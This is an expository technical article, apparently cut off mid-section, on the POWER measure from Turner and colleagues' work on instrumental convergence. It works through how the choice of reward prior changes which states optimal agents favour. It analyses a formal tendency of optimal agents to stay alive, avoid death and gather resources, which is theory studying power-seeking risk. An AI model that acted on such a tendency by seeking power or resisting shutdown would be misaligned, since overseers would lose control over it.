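# Reward priors over states, features, outcomes and programs in average-optimal-value measures of power

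## Average optimal value and the reward prior it depends on

POWER is a formal measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in general. The POWER of a situation is the reward per step that an ideal agent could collect from there on, averaged over many possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced the measure to formalize an older claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 had argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, answered that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never developed an instinct to dominate. Turner and colleagues asked whether the tendency to pursue these intermediate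 goals could follow from the structure of an environment alone, without assuming human-like instincts.

In this theory, a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the environment. A reward prior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions, sets the weight of each goal in the average. A different prior gives different scores and can change which of two situations scores higher.

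### Environments, policies and optimal value

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its current state. For example, in the video game Pac-Man, the states are the possible game screens, and the transition function covers the rules and the behaviour of the ghosts. An MDP usually also includes a reward function, but Turner and colleagues leave it out and use a "rewardless" MDP so that they can hold the environment fixed while the goal varies.

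A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. An agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted.

Each policy, followed from a starting state, has a visit distribution, which is a vector whose entries give the discounted time the agent spends in each state. Suppose the agent starts in state s1, which leads to either s2 or s3, both terminal states that the agent can never leave. If the agent goes to s2, the entry for s1 is 1, the entry for s2 is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), and the entry for s3 is 0. The entries of any visit distribution sum to 1/(1−γ).

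The value of a policy for a given goal is the sum, over all states, of each state's reward times its entry in the policy's visit distribution. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. Because the environment affects this calculation only through the set of available visit distributions, and the goal only through the rewards, we can hold the environment fixed and average over the rewards.

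### The definition of POWER

For a state s and discount rate γ, the definition is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward of s itself and E is the average over the reward prior. The subtraction removes a reward that the agent receives whatever it does next, so that a state earns no POWER merely by being pleasant to occupy. What remains is a sum of future rewards with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights total γ/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average per step, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too. At γ = 0 and γ = 1 the formula breaks down, and Turner and colleagues use the limits instead.

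To compute POWER, we first find the optimal value for each reward function and then average these values over reward functions. The agent therefore knows its goal when it acts, even though the person computing POWER does not. If the agent instead had to choose one policy before learning its goal, and every state had the same expected reward, every policy would do equally well on average and all states would have the same average value.

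Turner and colleagues illustrate average optimal value with an agent that periodically receives a task drawn from a known distribution, with enough downtime between tasks to reach any state. The best place for the agent to wait for its next task is the state with the highest average optimal value. In this example, the reward prior describes how tasks are actually drawn. When the question is about an agent whose goal nobody knows, there may be no such process, and the prior is then either someone's beliefs about the goal or a stipulation.

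In average-optimal-value measures of power, a reward function represents a goal that the agent already has and pursues perfectly. In machine learning, the same term refers to the signal that shapes a system during training. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner and Riggs, 2019) is an informal introduction to the theory. In May 2023, Turner added a note describing the post as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

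### The independent-state prior

Most worked examples use the independent-state prior, in which the reward of each state is drawn independently from a single probability distribution X over numbers. Technical papers call such rewards IID (independent and identically distributed) over states. X is usually uniform between 0 and 1, which has the highest entropy of any distribution on that interval and in this sense assumes the least about the goal.

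Turner and Riggs assumed independence partly for convenience. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* says that without some such restriction, there could be "silly situations" in which only one state ever carries any reward, so most goals favour going there. Turner and Riggs did not expect realistic tasks to have independent rewards, and offered the assumption as a starting point.

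With uniform rewards the arithmetic is short. Let an agent choose the best of n terminal states. All n rewards are at most x with probability xⁿ, so the largest of them has density n·xⁿ⁻¹, and its mean is the integral of n·xⁿ from 0 to 1:

E[largest of n uniform draws] = n/(n+1)

POWER is 1/2 with one reachable terminal state, 2/3 with two, 3/4 with three and 4/5 with four. It rises because each additional state is another chance at a high reward, but the gain shrinks quickly. Going from n states to n+1 adds only 1/((n+1)(n+2)).

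Turner and colleagues also find the lowest and highest possible POWER under an independent-state prior. POWER is lowest at a state from which every policy produces the same visit distribution, where it equals the mean of X. It is highest at a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there. POWER at such a state equals the expected maximum of as many draws from X as the environment has states.

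### Three options against two

A small example will serve to compare priors. State L leads in one step to any of three terminal states, a1, a2 and a3. State R leads in one step to either of two others, b1 and b2. From L, an optimal agent goes to whichever of the three has the highest reward and stays there forever, so

V*(L, γ) = R(L) + (γ/(1−γ)) · max(R(a1), R(a2), R(a3))

Subtracting R(L) and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ leaves only the maximum. With independent uniform rewards, its mean is 3/4. The same steps give 2/3 for state R. The discount rate cancels out, so L has more POWER than R however far-sighted the agent is.

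That is true of this example but not of a slightly different one. Suppose the agent starts from a state W whose only exit leads to L, and reaches its three options from there. The POWER of W is then (1−γ)·1/2 + γ·3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4, because the forced first step earns the average reward of 1/2 and the agent chooses among the three options only afterwards. W has more POWER than R only if γ is above 2/3. Turner and colleagues use a graph of this shape to show that waiting reduces an agent's control over the future, and that the loss is smaller for a far-sighted agent.

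If X favours high rewards instead of being uniform, with probability x² of a reward below x, the scores of L and R become 6/7 and 4/5. Their order doesn't change, and it is the same under every independent-state prior in which rewards vary, because the best of three draws from a distribution is on average better than the best of two.

But this order depends on all five terminal states drawing their rewards from the same distribution. If the rewards of a1, a2 and a3 are uniform between 0 and 1/2, while those of b1 and b2 stay uniform between 0 and 1, L's POWER falls to 3/8 and R's remains 2/3. If the prior instead puts all its weight on one reward function, with reward 1 at b1 and 0 everywhere else, R has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and L has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues also consider such single-state priors, and write that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution."

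The transitions are the same in these cases, with three exits from L and two from R. The claim that L offers more power because it offers more options therefore depends on a prior under which all options are equally promising in advance.

### More POWER and more often optimal

POWER describes states, but the instrumental convergence thesis is about what agents do, so Turner and colleagues define a second quantity, optimality probability. This is the probability, under the reward prior, that a given action is optimal.

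Suppose the example also has a starting state from which the agent can move to L or R. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the optimal move is the one that leads to whichever of the five terminal states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, so moving to L is optimal with probability 3/5 and moving to R with probability 2/5. With γ close to 0, the agent compares only the rewards of L and R, and each move is optimal with probability 1/2. So when the agent is far-sighted, the move that leads to more POWER is also more likely to be optimal.

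The action that leads to a state with higher POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a counterexample with independent uniform rewards in the limit γ = 1. The agent can go north to a state with POWER 3/4 or north-east to a state with POWER 2/3, but going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and going north-east with probability 2/3.

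One environment with these numbers has four states. From s1 the agent can go north to s2 or north-east to s3. From s2 it can stay or move to s3, from s3 it can stay or move to s4, and at s4 it can only stay. An agent at s2 can settle in any of three states, which gives 3/4, and an agent at s3 can settle in either of two, which gives 2/3. But an agent at s1 that wants to end up at s3 or s4 does better by going straight to s3. Going north is best only when s2 is the best place to settle, which is true for one goal in three.

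Turner gave a more everyday version in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk. Suppose you can teleport anywhere on Earth except one location, and could spend an extra step upgrading your ability to include it. The upgrade increases your power a little, but for nearly every destination it is optimal to go there immediately.

POWER and optimality probability diverge because POWER averages optimal values, while optimality probability counts the goals for which an action is optimal. Multiplying every reward in a reward function by ten leaves the same actions optimal, but the scaled copy contributes ten times as much to an average of optimal values. POWER therefore depends on the scale that a prior gives to each goal, whereas optimality probability does not change with scale as long as the probabilities of the goals stay the same. A claim that "most goals favour gaining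 power" has to be about optimality probability, so a proof about POWER alone does not establish it.

### What someone must supply before computing it

Whoever computes POWER has to supply a list of states, decide what rewards attach to, and choose a distribution over the resulting reward functions, because the definition doesn't specify any of these.

The list of states in a model can affect whether agents tend to prefer survival. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Turner the example of Pac-Man. If the game ends with a screen that displays the final score, there are many possible end screens, most of them available only to a player who survives for a while. Far-sighted agents with randomly drawn goals will therefore mostly avoid an early death. Turner agreed that if every game instead ended with the same "game over" screen, agents who care only about average reward over the long run would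 not necessarily tend to prefer survival. Displaying the score makes a difference because an independent-state prior assigns a separately drawn reward to every screen that the model distinguishes.

Doing without a reward prior would not remove this dependence. Empowerment, an alternative measure that Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani described in 2014, is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about, so L would score log 3 and R log 2. The calculation uses no goals, but someone must still decide which observations count as different and choose n. Turner and colleagues object to the choice of n in particular, and describe an environment in which empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never approaches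 a limit as n grows.

The definition above assigns rewards to states. Rewards could also be assigned to features that several states share, to final outcomes, or to whole histories of what an agent did and saw. Each choice changes what it means to treat goals evenly.

Average optimal value also idealises the agent by assuming it follows the best possible policy. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you therefore have the power to win the lottery. To deal with such cases, Turner and colleagues sketch a variant of POWER that instead uses the policy an actual learning procedure would find. This variant still averages over a reward prior, but it allows an agent to gain power by learning while staying in the same state.

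*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), the version published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, derives its results from symmetries of the environment and does not assume that rewards are independent. Its theorems are often misread as applying only to independent rewards. Early drafts did make that assumption, and the informal introduction by Turner and Riggs follows one of them, which probably explains why the misreading has lasted. A note added to the introduction in July 2021 records that the theorems no longer need the assumption. The published paper's central theorem on POWER covers any bounded distribution over reward functions and compares it with the variants obtained by permuting which states get which rewards. For L and R, this means that a prior favouring b1 can put R ahead, as in the single-state case above, but across all the permutations of that prior R comes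 out ahead no more often than L.

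## Rewards built from features of states

Under an independent-state prior, two game screens that differ by a single pixel can have completely different rewards. People rarely write reward functions like that. Turner (2022), in a post on his site turntrout, gives the examples of Pac-Man, who gains points by eating dots, and a football AI that gains points by scoring touchdowns. Shuffling those rewards across states would usually produce a goal that nobody would plausibly specify, with no simple rule for which states have high or low rewards. In an environment with a trillion states, no designer could set every reward separately.

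A feature prior makes rewards depend on a few properties of states, such as their colour or the resources they contain. It can strengthen, weaken or reverse the tendencies found under independent rewards, and the results also depend on how the features are measured.

### Drawing weights instead of rewards

A feature map φ describes each state s by a list of k numbers, φ(s). A goal is then a list of k weights, w, and the reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features:

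R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

If each row of a matrix Φ lists the features of one state, the whole reward function is r = Φw. A linear feature prior is a probability distribution over the weights w, so one draw of w fixes the rewards of all states.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses reward functions of this kind for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The features count how many of each item the player holds, and the weights set the value of each kind of item, for example 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. The agent receives this reward at the end of the episode, so the four weights determine the value of every possible final screen.

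Suppose the weights have covariance matrix Σ. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, derive the covariance that such a model creates between any two of its outputs. For rewards it is

Cov(R(s), R(s′)) = φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s′)

and the matrix for all states at once is ΦΣΦᵀ. With independent weights of variance 1, the covariance of two rewards is just the dot product of the two feature lists. Two states with no feature in common have uncorrelated rewards, and two states with identical features always have the same reward.

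The independent-state prior is the case in which every state is its own feature, so Φ is the identity matrix and the weights are the rewards.

Conversely, one can write any reward prior as a feature prior by using one feature per state and giving the weights the joint distribution of the rewards. If the rewards are jointly normal with mean zero, one can instead choose features that make the weights independent, even if the rewards are not. *Sparsifying Suprema of Gaussian Processes* (2024) cites as a standard fact that any finite set of jointly normal variables with mean zero can be written as t·g, where g is a shared vector of independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1) and each variable has its own fixed vector t. Here t is a state's feature vector and g is the weight vector.

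So someone who prefers independent rewards and someone who prefers features can each write down the other's prior. They disagree about correlation, meaning which states tend to be good or bad together. Independence is also an assumption about correlation, because it implies that learning one state's reward reveals nothing about any other's.

A prior with fewer features than states cannot represent every reward function. Rasmussen and Williams note that when there are fewer features than points, the joint distribution of the outputs is singular, with a covariance matrix whose rank is the number of features. With three features and five states, for example, the possible reward functions fill only a three-dimensional subspace of a five-dimensional space.

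### Three exits of one colour

In the three-and-two example, suppose the exits from L (a1, a2 and a3) are all red, while those from R are blue (b1) and green (b2). A goal gives each colour a weight drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Unattributed scores in this section, including those for this example, are calculated here from the definition of POWER.

All three exits from L now have the same reward, so the agent gains nothing by choosing among them, and the POWER of L is the average weight of red, 1/2. From R, the agent can pick the better of two independent colours, which gives 2/3. Under independent rewards, L had a POWER of 3/4 and R had 2/3, so the order has reversed.

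For a far-sighted agent choosing between L and R, the move more likely to be optimal also switches from L to R. Moving to L was optimal with probability 3/5 under independent rewards. Under feature-based rewards, it is optimal only when red has the highest of the three weights, which happens with probability 1/3.

Only the number of different colours within reach matters under this prior. If a1 and a2 are red and a3 is yellow, L and R tie at 2/3. If all three a-states have different colours, L returns to 3/4.

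All of these cases have the same transitions and the same number of exits. Whether L really offers more options than R depends on whether a1, a2 and a3 differ in ways that matter for goals.

### How much correlation reverses the order

Options are often neither identical nor unrelated. To cover the cases in between, let the reward of each a-state be the sum of a shared part and an individual part:

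R(aᵢ) = √ρ · c + √(1−ρ) · eᵢ

Here c, e₁, e₂, e₃ and the rewards of b1 and b2 are independent standard normal variables. Each a-state's reward still has variance 1, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The a-states share one feature with value √ρ, and each terminal state also has its own feature. The rewards are independent when ρ = 0, and the three a-states are interchangeable when ρ = 1, as in the colour example.

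The shared part adds the same amount to every exit from L, so it has no effect on the agent's choice, and its average is zero. Only the individual parts contribute:

POWER(L) = √(1−ρ) · 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.846 · √(1−ρ)

POWER(R) = 1/√π ≈ 0.564

The two constants are the expected maxima of three and two standard normal draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected gap between the largest and smallest draw as 1.693 for three draws and 1.128 for two. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the expected maximum is half of this gap, which agrees with both constants.

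The scores are equal when √(1−ρ) = 2/3, or ρ = 5/9. L has more POWER below that correlation, and R has more above it.

| Correlation among the a-states | POWER of L | POWER of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.846 | 0.564 |
| 0.25 | 0.733 | 0.564 |
| 0.50 | 0.598 | 0.564 |
| 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 0.75 | 0.423 | 0.564 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.564 |

A single option scores 0 on this scale instead of 1/2, because the average reward is now 0.

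The threshold rises with the number of options. If L had ten exits instead of three, the threshold would be about 0.87 by Cook's figures, and with a hundred exits it would be about 0.95. A large set of similar options can therefore still beat two unrelated ones, unless the similar ones are almost identical.

The reversal also requires the correlation to differ between the two sets of exits. If b1 and b2 also had correlation ρ, both scores would shrink by the factor √(1−ρ), and L would stay ahead for every ρ below 1. Correlation between an a-state and a b-state affects neither score, because each state's POWER depends only on its own exits. It can affect optimality probability, which compares the two sets of exits for each goal.

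One prior used in machine learning is an example of how correlated rewards can leave a ranking unchanged. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) studies agents that train in an environment before they are given a task, and scores them by their average performance over a prior on reward functions. He considers a "white noise" prior, with an independent normal reward at every state, and a smoother "Dirichlet" prior, which gives less probability to reward functions that change a lot across recorded transitions, so neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards.

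In the three-and-two example, the Dirichlet prior makes the rewards of a1, a2 and a3 correlated because each is next to L, and those of b1 and b2 correlated because both are next to R. But suppose every exit appears equally often in the data, and every terminal state does too. Once the reward of L is fixed, the rewards of the a-states vary independently around a common value, and the rewards of the b-states vary by the same amount around a value set by R. Both scores are then the independent-reward scores multiplied by the same factor, so L still has the higher score.

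Covariance determines the whole prior only when rewards are normal with a known mean. Ollivier also describes "scattered" priors, in which randomly chosen goal states get random weights and every other reward is zero. In an example with one goal among the five terminal states, the weight is standard normal and rewards are rescaled to variance 1. The rewards are uncorrelated but not independent, since at most one of them is nonzero. L then scores 0.54 and R scores 0.36, compared with 0.85 and 0.56 for independent normal rewards with the same covariance matrix. As the number of goal states grows, scattered priors approach white noise.

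### Features that strengthen or weaken a tendency

Turner's post contains a small environment in which features increase the tendency to keep options open. The agent starts in the middle of a six-state grid. An unmarked square and a triangle are to its left, and an unmarked square, a circle and a star are to its right. The agent can stay where it is or move along the arrows, and it maximises average reward per step.

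If every state has its own reward, there are two places to settle on the left and three on the right. The earlier theorems then guarantee that at least half of the ways of shuffling any given reward function across states favour going right. The guarantee is no higher because three places contain only one complete copy of a set of two. Turner mentions a stronger conjecture that would raise the guarantee to 3/5.

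Now let the features record only which shape the agent is standing on. The unmarked squares have no features and always give zero reward, so they no longer distinguish left from right. One shape remains on the left and two on the right, and at least 2/3 of the ways of shuffling any list of weights favour going right. Merging states strengthens the guarantee because it removes a larger share of the options on the left than on the right.

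A calculation with independent standard normal weights supports the same conclusion. Going right is strictly best for 7/12 of goals and going left for 7/24. For the remaining 1/8, all three weights are negative, so the agent does equally well by settling on an unmarked square on either side. For a far-sighted agent, POWER is 0.40 at the unmarked square on the left and 0.68 at the one on the right. If each state had an independent normal reward instead, the values would be 0.56 and 0.85, which are proportionally closer.

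Features can just as easily weaken a tendency. In Turner's example, one feature equals 1 if the agent is dead and the other equals 1 if it is alive. If every state has its own reward, goals that favour survival might outnumber those that favour death by 1,000 to 1 or more, because there are many more ways to be alive. If reward instead depends only on these two features, the ratio tends to be 1 to 1, because all the ways of being alive get the same reward.

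In this example, staying alive and dying have the same optimality probability but different POWER. Suppose the two weights are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a living agent can choose to die at any time. Staying alive is optimal for half of all goals. A living agent has a POWER of 2/3 because it can choose the better of the two weights, while a dead agent has only one option and a POWER of 1/2. An agent that always moved towards more POWER would therefore stay alive, even though dying is optimal for half of the goals in the prior.

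In the shape example, a symmetry between the states carried over to the features. This happens when swapping two states and then reading their features gives the same result as reading the features first and then swapping them.

### The choice of units

So far each feature has been a label that a state either has or lacks. Many features are quantities, such as an amount of fuel, and for these features the unit of measurement affects POWER.

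Consider a state that offers just two options, with feature lists x and y. The best reward available is

max(w·x, w·y) = ½ w·(x + y) + ½ |w·(x − y)|

With independent standard normal weights, the first term averages to zero. In the second, w·(x − y) is a normal variable whose standard deviation is the distance between x and y. Its average absolute value is this distance times √(2/π), so

POWER = (distance between x and y) / √(2π) ≈ 0.40 · distance

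Suppose the first feature is kilograms of iron and the second is quarts of fuel. From state P, the agent can end up with nothing or one kilogram of iron, so its options are (0, 0) and (1, 0). From state Q, it can end up with nothing or two quarts of fuel, so its options are (0, 0) and (0, 2). P scores 0.40 and Q scores 0.80.

If fuel is measured in gallons instead of quarts, at four quarts to the gallon, Q's second option becomes (0, 0.5) and its score falls to 0.20, half that of P. The environment and the set of possible reward functions are the same. But a standard normal weight per gallon corresponds to a weight per quart with a standard deviation of 1/4, so goals that put a lot of weight on fuel are much rarer. Drawing the weights from a standard normal distribution therefore gives a different prior in each system of units.

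Ollivier's work contains a way to remove this dependence. Let C be the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ over some distribution of states, and draw the weights from a normal distribution with covariance C⁻¹. Dividing a feature by 4 then multiplies its typical weight by 4, so the distribution of rewards stays the same. Replacing the features with linear combinations of them, such as the sum and difference of two resources, also leaves the distribution unchanged, as long as the old features can be recovered from the new ones.

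In the example, if C is an equally weighted average over the four options of P and Q, both states score 0.80, whether the fuel is in quarts or gallons. But C depends on the distribution of states. If the outcome with fuel made up 1/8 of the distribution instead of 1/4, and the outcome with iron still made up 1/4, Q's score would rise to 1.13 and P's would remain 0.80. The outcome with fuel would get a larger typical reward because the method scales up the rewards for rarer features.

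In Ollivier's white noise prior, the variance of a state's reward is inversely proportional to the state's share of the data. A state that makes up 1% of the data has a reward variance of 100, while one that makes up 25% has a variance of 4. The rewards are independent, but they have the same distribution only if all states are equally common in the data.

Using C⁻¹ therefore replaces a choice of units with a choice of state distribution. That may be an improvement when there is a natural dataset, as there often is in machine learning. Using C⁻¹ doesn't help with non-linear changes to the features, such as recording the logarithm of the amount of fuel instead of the amount itself, because these change which reward functions the features can produce.

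### POWER as width

The result for two options is a special case of a geometric formula for POWER. For each policy π followed from s, let x(π) be the discounted average of the features of the states that the agent visits after its initial visit to s:

x(π) = ((1−γ)/γ) · Φᵀ(f(π) − e(s))

Here f(π) is the policy's visit distribution, and e(s) is the vector with a 1 for state s and 0 elsewhere, which removes the initial visit. Let K be the set of all these feature averages. The value of a policy depends on the environment only through x(π), so

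POWER(s, γ) = E[max of w·x over all x in K]

The width of K in a given direction is the distance between the two closest parallel planes that enclose K and are perpendicular to that direction. Its mean width is the average of this over all directions. If the distribution of w favours no direction, then

POWER(s, γ) = ½ · (mean width of K) · E[length of w]

The factor of ½ appears because w and −w are equally likely, and the best values for the two opposite directions add up to the width. *Gaussian Mean Width and Effective Dimension* (Nobel, 2023) gives the facts behind this formula for independent standard normal weights. In that case, the direction of w is uniform and independent of its length.

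According to Nobel, rotating K, shifting it, or adding the points between its members doesn't change its mean width. Rotating K preserves the distances between options, but stretching one axis, for example by changing its units, generally changes them.

Adding an option whose features lie between those of existing options does not increase POWER. If P also led to a third terminal state with half a kilogram of iron, its score would still be 0.40, because no goal of this form makes half a kilogram better than both nothing and a full kilogram. Under independent normal rewards, the third state would raise the score from 0.56 to 0.85.

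For rewards over states, Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution dominated if no reward function makes it strictly better than every alternative. Alternating between two states is dominated, for example, when the agent could stay in either one. Rewards built from features leave more distributions that can never be strictly best. Settling in the state with half a kilogram of iron can be the unique best choice when that state can have any reward, but not when reward is proportional to iron.

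With two features and standard normal weights, POWER is the perimeter of the smallest convex region containing K, divided by 2√(2π). This follows because the mean width of a convex region in the plane is its perimeter divided by π. On the right-hand side of Turner's grid, the available feature lists for circle and star are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). These form a triangle with perimeter 2 + √2, which gives the score of 0.68 above.

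Nobel's bounds also imply that the number of features can limit POWER however many states there are. If every feature average has length at most 1, POWER under standard normal weights is at most √k for k features. With four features it can't exceed 2, even if the agent has a million states. With independent standard normal rewards, POWER has no such ceiling and is already about 2.5 with a hundred options. Under a feature prior, POWER depends on how widely the options are spread out in feature space, so adding many states in the middle may not increase it.

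### Positive and negative weights

Adding the same feature values to all of a state's options leaves its POWER unchanged only if the weights average to zero. In the colour example, the average weight did not affect the ranking because every terminal state had exactly one colour. The average weight can determine the ranking when some states have more of every feature than others.

Turner illustrates this with a grid whose features are the agent's coordinates. The agent starts at (0, 0). On the left it can settle at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and on the right at (1, 0) or (1, 1). The permutation argument does not guarantee that at least half of the variants of any goal favour going right, even though the two sides look like mirror images. Swapping the two coordinates leaves the minus signs in place, so it can't turn the options on the left into options on the right. For example, if both weights are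 −1, the agent goes left, and swapping the equal weights changes nothing.

The scores here depend on the assumed signs of the weights. If the weights are independent standard normals, the two sides have the same POWER, 0.40, and going right is optimal for half of all goals. If the weights are uniform between 0 and 1, a far-sighted agent on the right settles at (1, 1), for an average reward of 1, while on the left its best option is to stay at (−1, 0), for an average of −1/2. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 0, the two sides' scores are swapped.

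Turner and Tadepalli make a similar assumption about Montezuma's Revenge. They consider a learning algorithm that can explore the first room and three rooms to its right. A player that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key, and one that leaves can also finish with a sword or with both items. They assume that every item has a positive weight and that no two weights are equal. They reason that if training produces a policy that stays in the first room, the key must have a larger weight than the sword, so swapping the two weights would lead to a policy that leaves to get the sword.

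For an agent that optimises perfectly, assuming positive weights is enough to make leaving optimal, since a sword and a key together are then always worth more than a key alone. Without that assumption, leaving is optimal only when the sword's weight is positive. The inventories available outside the first room are the same as those inside it with one sword added, so with standard normal weights both sets have the same width and a POWER of 0.40, and leaving is optimal for half of all goals. In this version, the tendency to leave comes entirely from the assumption that items are worth having. That assumption is reasonable for a game whose designers award points for collecting things, but it concerns the designers' choices rather than the structure of the environment.

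Turner reaches a similar conclusion about StarCraft II, a strategy game, using a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end as the reward. If all the weights are zero, training has no effect, and the agent quickly loses. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and is then indifferent to losing. If at least one weight is positive, it learns to gather as much of that resource as it can, which requires staying in the game. The tendency to seek power therefore depends on which weights a designer might plausibly choose.

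Resources can still be useful as a means when their weights are negative. An agent may start with a large stockpile and lose reward for every unit it still holds at the end. To get rid of the stockpile, it may first need to build factories that use it up, or to stop an opponent from interfering, so the quickest way can involve gaining more control over the game.

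## Permutation theorems over states and over features

Changing the prior can reverse how two situations rank, so Turner and colleagues (2021) compare them across all the priors that result from permuting one prior's rewards among the states. Their argument doesn't need independent rewards, but it does need a list of states to permute. The same argument can support the opposite ranking if we permute features instead.

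### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

A permutation φ of the states rearranges a reward function so that state φ(s) gets the reward that s had. Doing this to every reward function in a prior, while keeping their probabilities, produces a permuted prior. The orbit of a prior is the set of all its permuted versions, including the original.

The earlier prior puts all its weight on one reward function, with reward 1 at b1 and 0 everywhere else. Its orbit contains one such prior for each state. L has more POWER if the rewarded state is a1, a2 or a3, and R has more if it is b1 or b2. If the rewarded state is L or R, both have POWER 0, because POWER excludes the reward of the state where the agent starts.

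L has at least as much POWER as R for "most" priors if, in every orbit,

(number of priors under which L has more POWER) ≥ (number under which R has more POWER)

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". Ties count for neither side, so an orbit passes even if it consists entirely of ties or splits evenly. L therefore scores at least as high as R in at least half of every orbit. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that L can't lose. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls the framework the Orbital Markov Model and keeps "most" in quotation marks when describing the result.

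Because the inequality has to hold in every orbit, it also covers priors that put all their weight on a single reward function. A result about "most" priors therefore also applies to the permuted versions of any one reward function.

### How a swap proves the result

The proof requires the options (visit distributions) at one state to include a copy of the options at the other. The options at L include a copy of those at R if some permutation of the states turns every option at R into an option at L. The permutation must also be its own inverse, so it swaps pairs of states and leaves the rest in place.

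In the three-and-two example, we can swap L with R, a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, and leave a3 fixed. Going from R to b1 and staying there becomes going from L to a1 and staying there. Likewise, going to b2 becomes going to a2.

Now suppose that R has more POWER than L under some prior D, and let φD be the prior after the swap. Under φD, the exits a1 and a2 have the rewards that b1 and b2 had under D, while a3 keeps its own. An agent at L can therefore do at least as well under φD as an agent at R could under D. An agent at R now has only the old rewards of a1 and a2 to choose from, so it can do no better than an agent at L could under D. Putting these together gives

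POWER(L) under φD ≥ POWER(R) under D > POWER(L) under D ≥ POWER(R) under φD

so L has more POWER under φD. Every prior that favours R thus has a partner in the same orbit that favours L. Two different priors can't have the same partner, because repeating the swap recovers the original. There are therefore at least as many priors in the orbit that favour L as priors that favour R.

For example, if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1/2 at the a-states and between 0 and 1 at the b-states, L scores 3/8 and R scores 2/3. After the swap, rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 at a1 and a2 and between 0 and 1/2 at the other three exits, so L scores about 0.68 and R scores 1/3.

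In the general version, Proposition 6.6 of the 2021 paper, s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded priors, at every discount rate, if the options at s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at s′. Dominated options don't matter because they are not strictly best for any reward function. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, as L does with a3, then it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most bounded priors, at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

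The copy has to match in timing as well as in number. State W, whose only exit leads to L, also gives access to three terminal states, but the agent reaches them one step later than an agent at R reaches its two. No permutation of states removes this delay, so Proposition 6.6 doesn't apply. Its conclusion would be false for some discount rates, because under independent uniform rewards W has more POWER than R only when γ is above 2/3. Turner and colleagues prove a separate result for γ = 1, where only the states in which the agent spends its time in the long run matter. W has three such options and R has two, so W has more POWER for most priors.

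Randomness can also prevent a match. Suppose an agent heading for one a-state ends up at a different one 1% of the time. Its options are now mixtures such as 99% a1 and 1% a2, and no permutation turns an option that always reaches b1 into such a mixture. The theorem no longer applies, even though the scores under independent rewards hardly change. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to meet, and they leave to future work the case where sets of options are "almost similar".

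The results also compare only two states at a time. Suppose another state T has a single exit, and the six terminal states have six different rewards. Across all assignments of these rewards, L beats R in 3/5 of cases and R beats T in 2/3. But the full order, L above R above T, holds in only 1/3 of cases, because the assignments that favour L over R need not favour R over T.

### Priors with only one variant

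Every state draws its reward independently from the same distribution, so permuting the states leaves an independent-state prior unchanged, and its orbit has only one element. L must score at least as high as R in at least half of every orbit, so it must do so under this prior. The theorem therefore fixes the direction of the ranking under every bounded independent-state prior, but not the scores of 3/4 and 2/3.

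The same is true of any prior that treats all states alike, whether or not their rewards are independent. For example, if every pair of states has equally correlated normal rewards, permuting the states changes nothing. Normal rewards are unbounded, but the proof for L and R only needs the averages to exist. The colour prior was different because it correlated some states' rewards more closely than others.

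One-element orbits can also be used to show that a claim about "most" priors is false. Turner and colleagues use them this way for the environment in which, under independent uniform rewards, going north leads to more POWER but is less likely to be optimal. At γ = 1, north leads to at least as much POWER for most priors. It can't also be at least as likely to be optimal for most priors, because that would have to hold under independent uniform rewards too. So an action that leads to at least as much POWER for most priors need not be at least as likely to be optimal for most priors.

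### Ten variants of the colour prior

The colour prior gives a1, a2 and a3 the same reward and makes R the more powerful state, so it is a good test of what the theorem implies.

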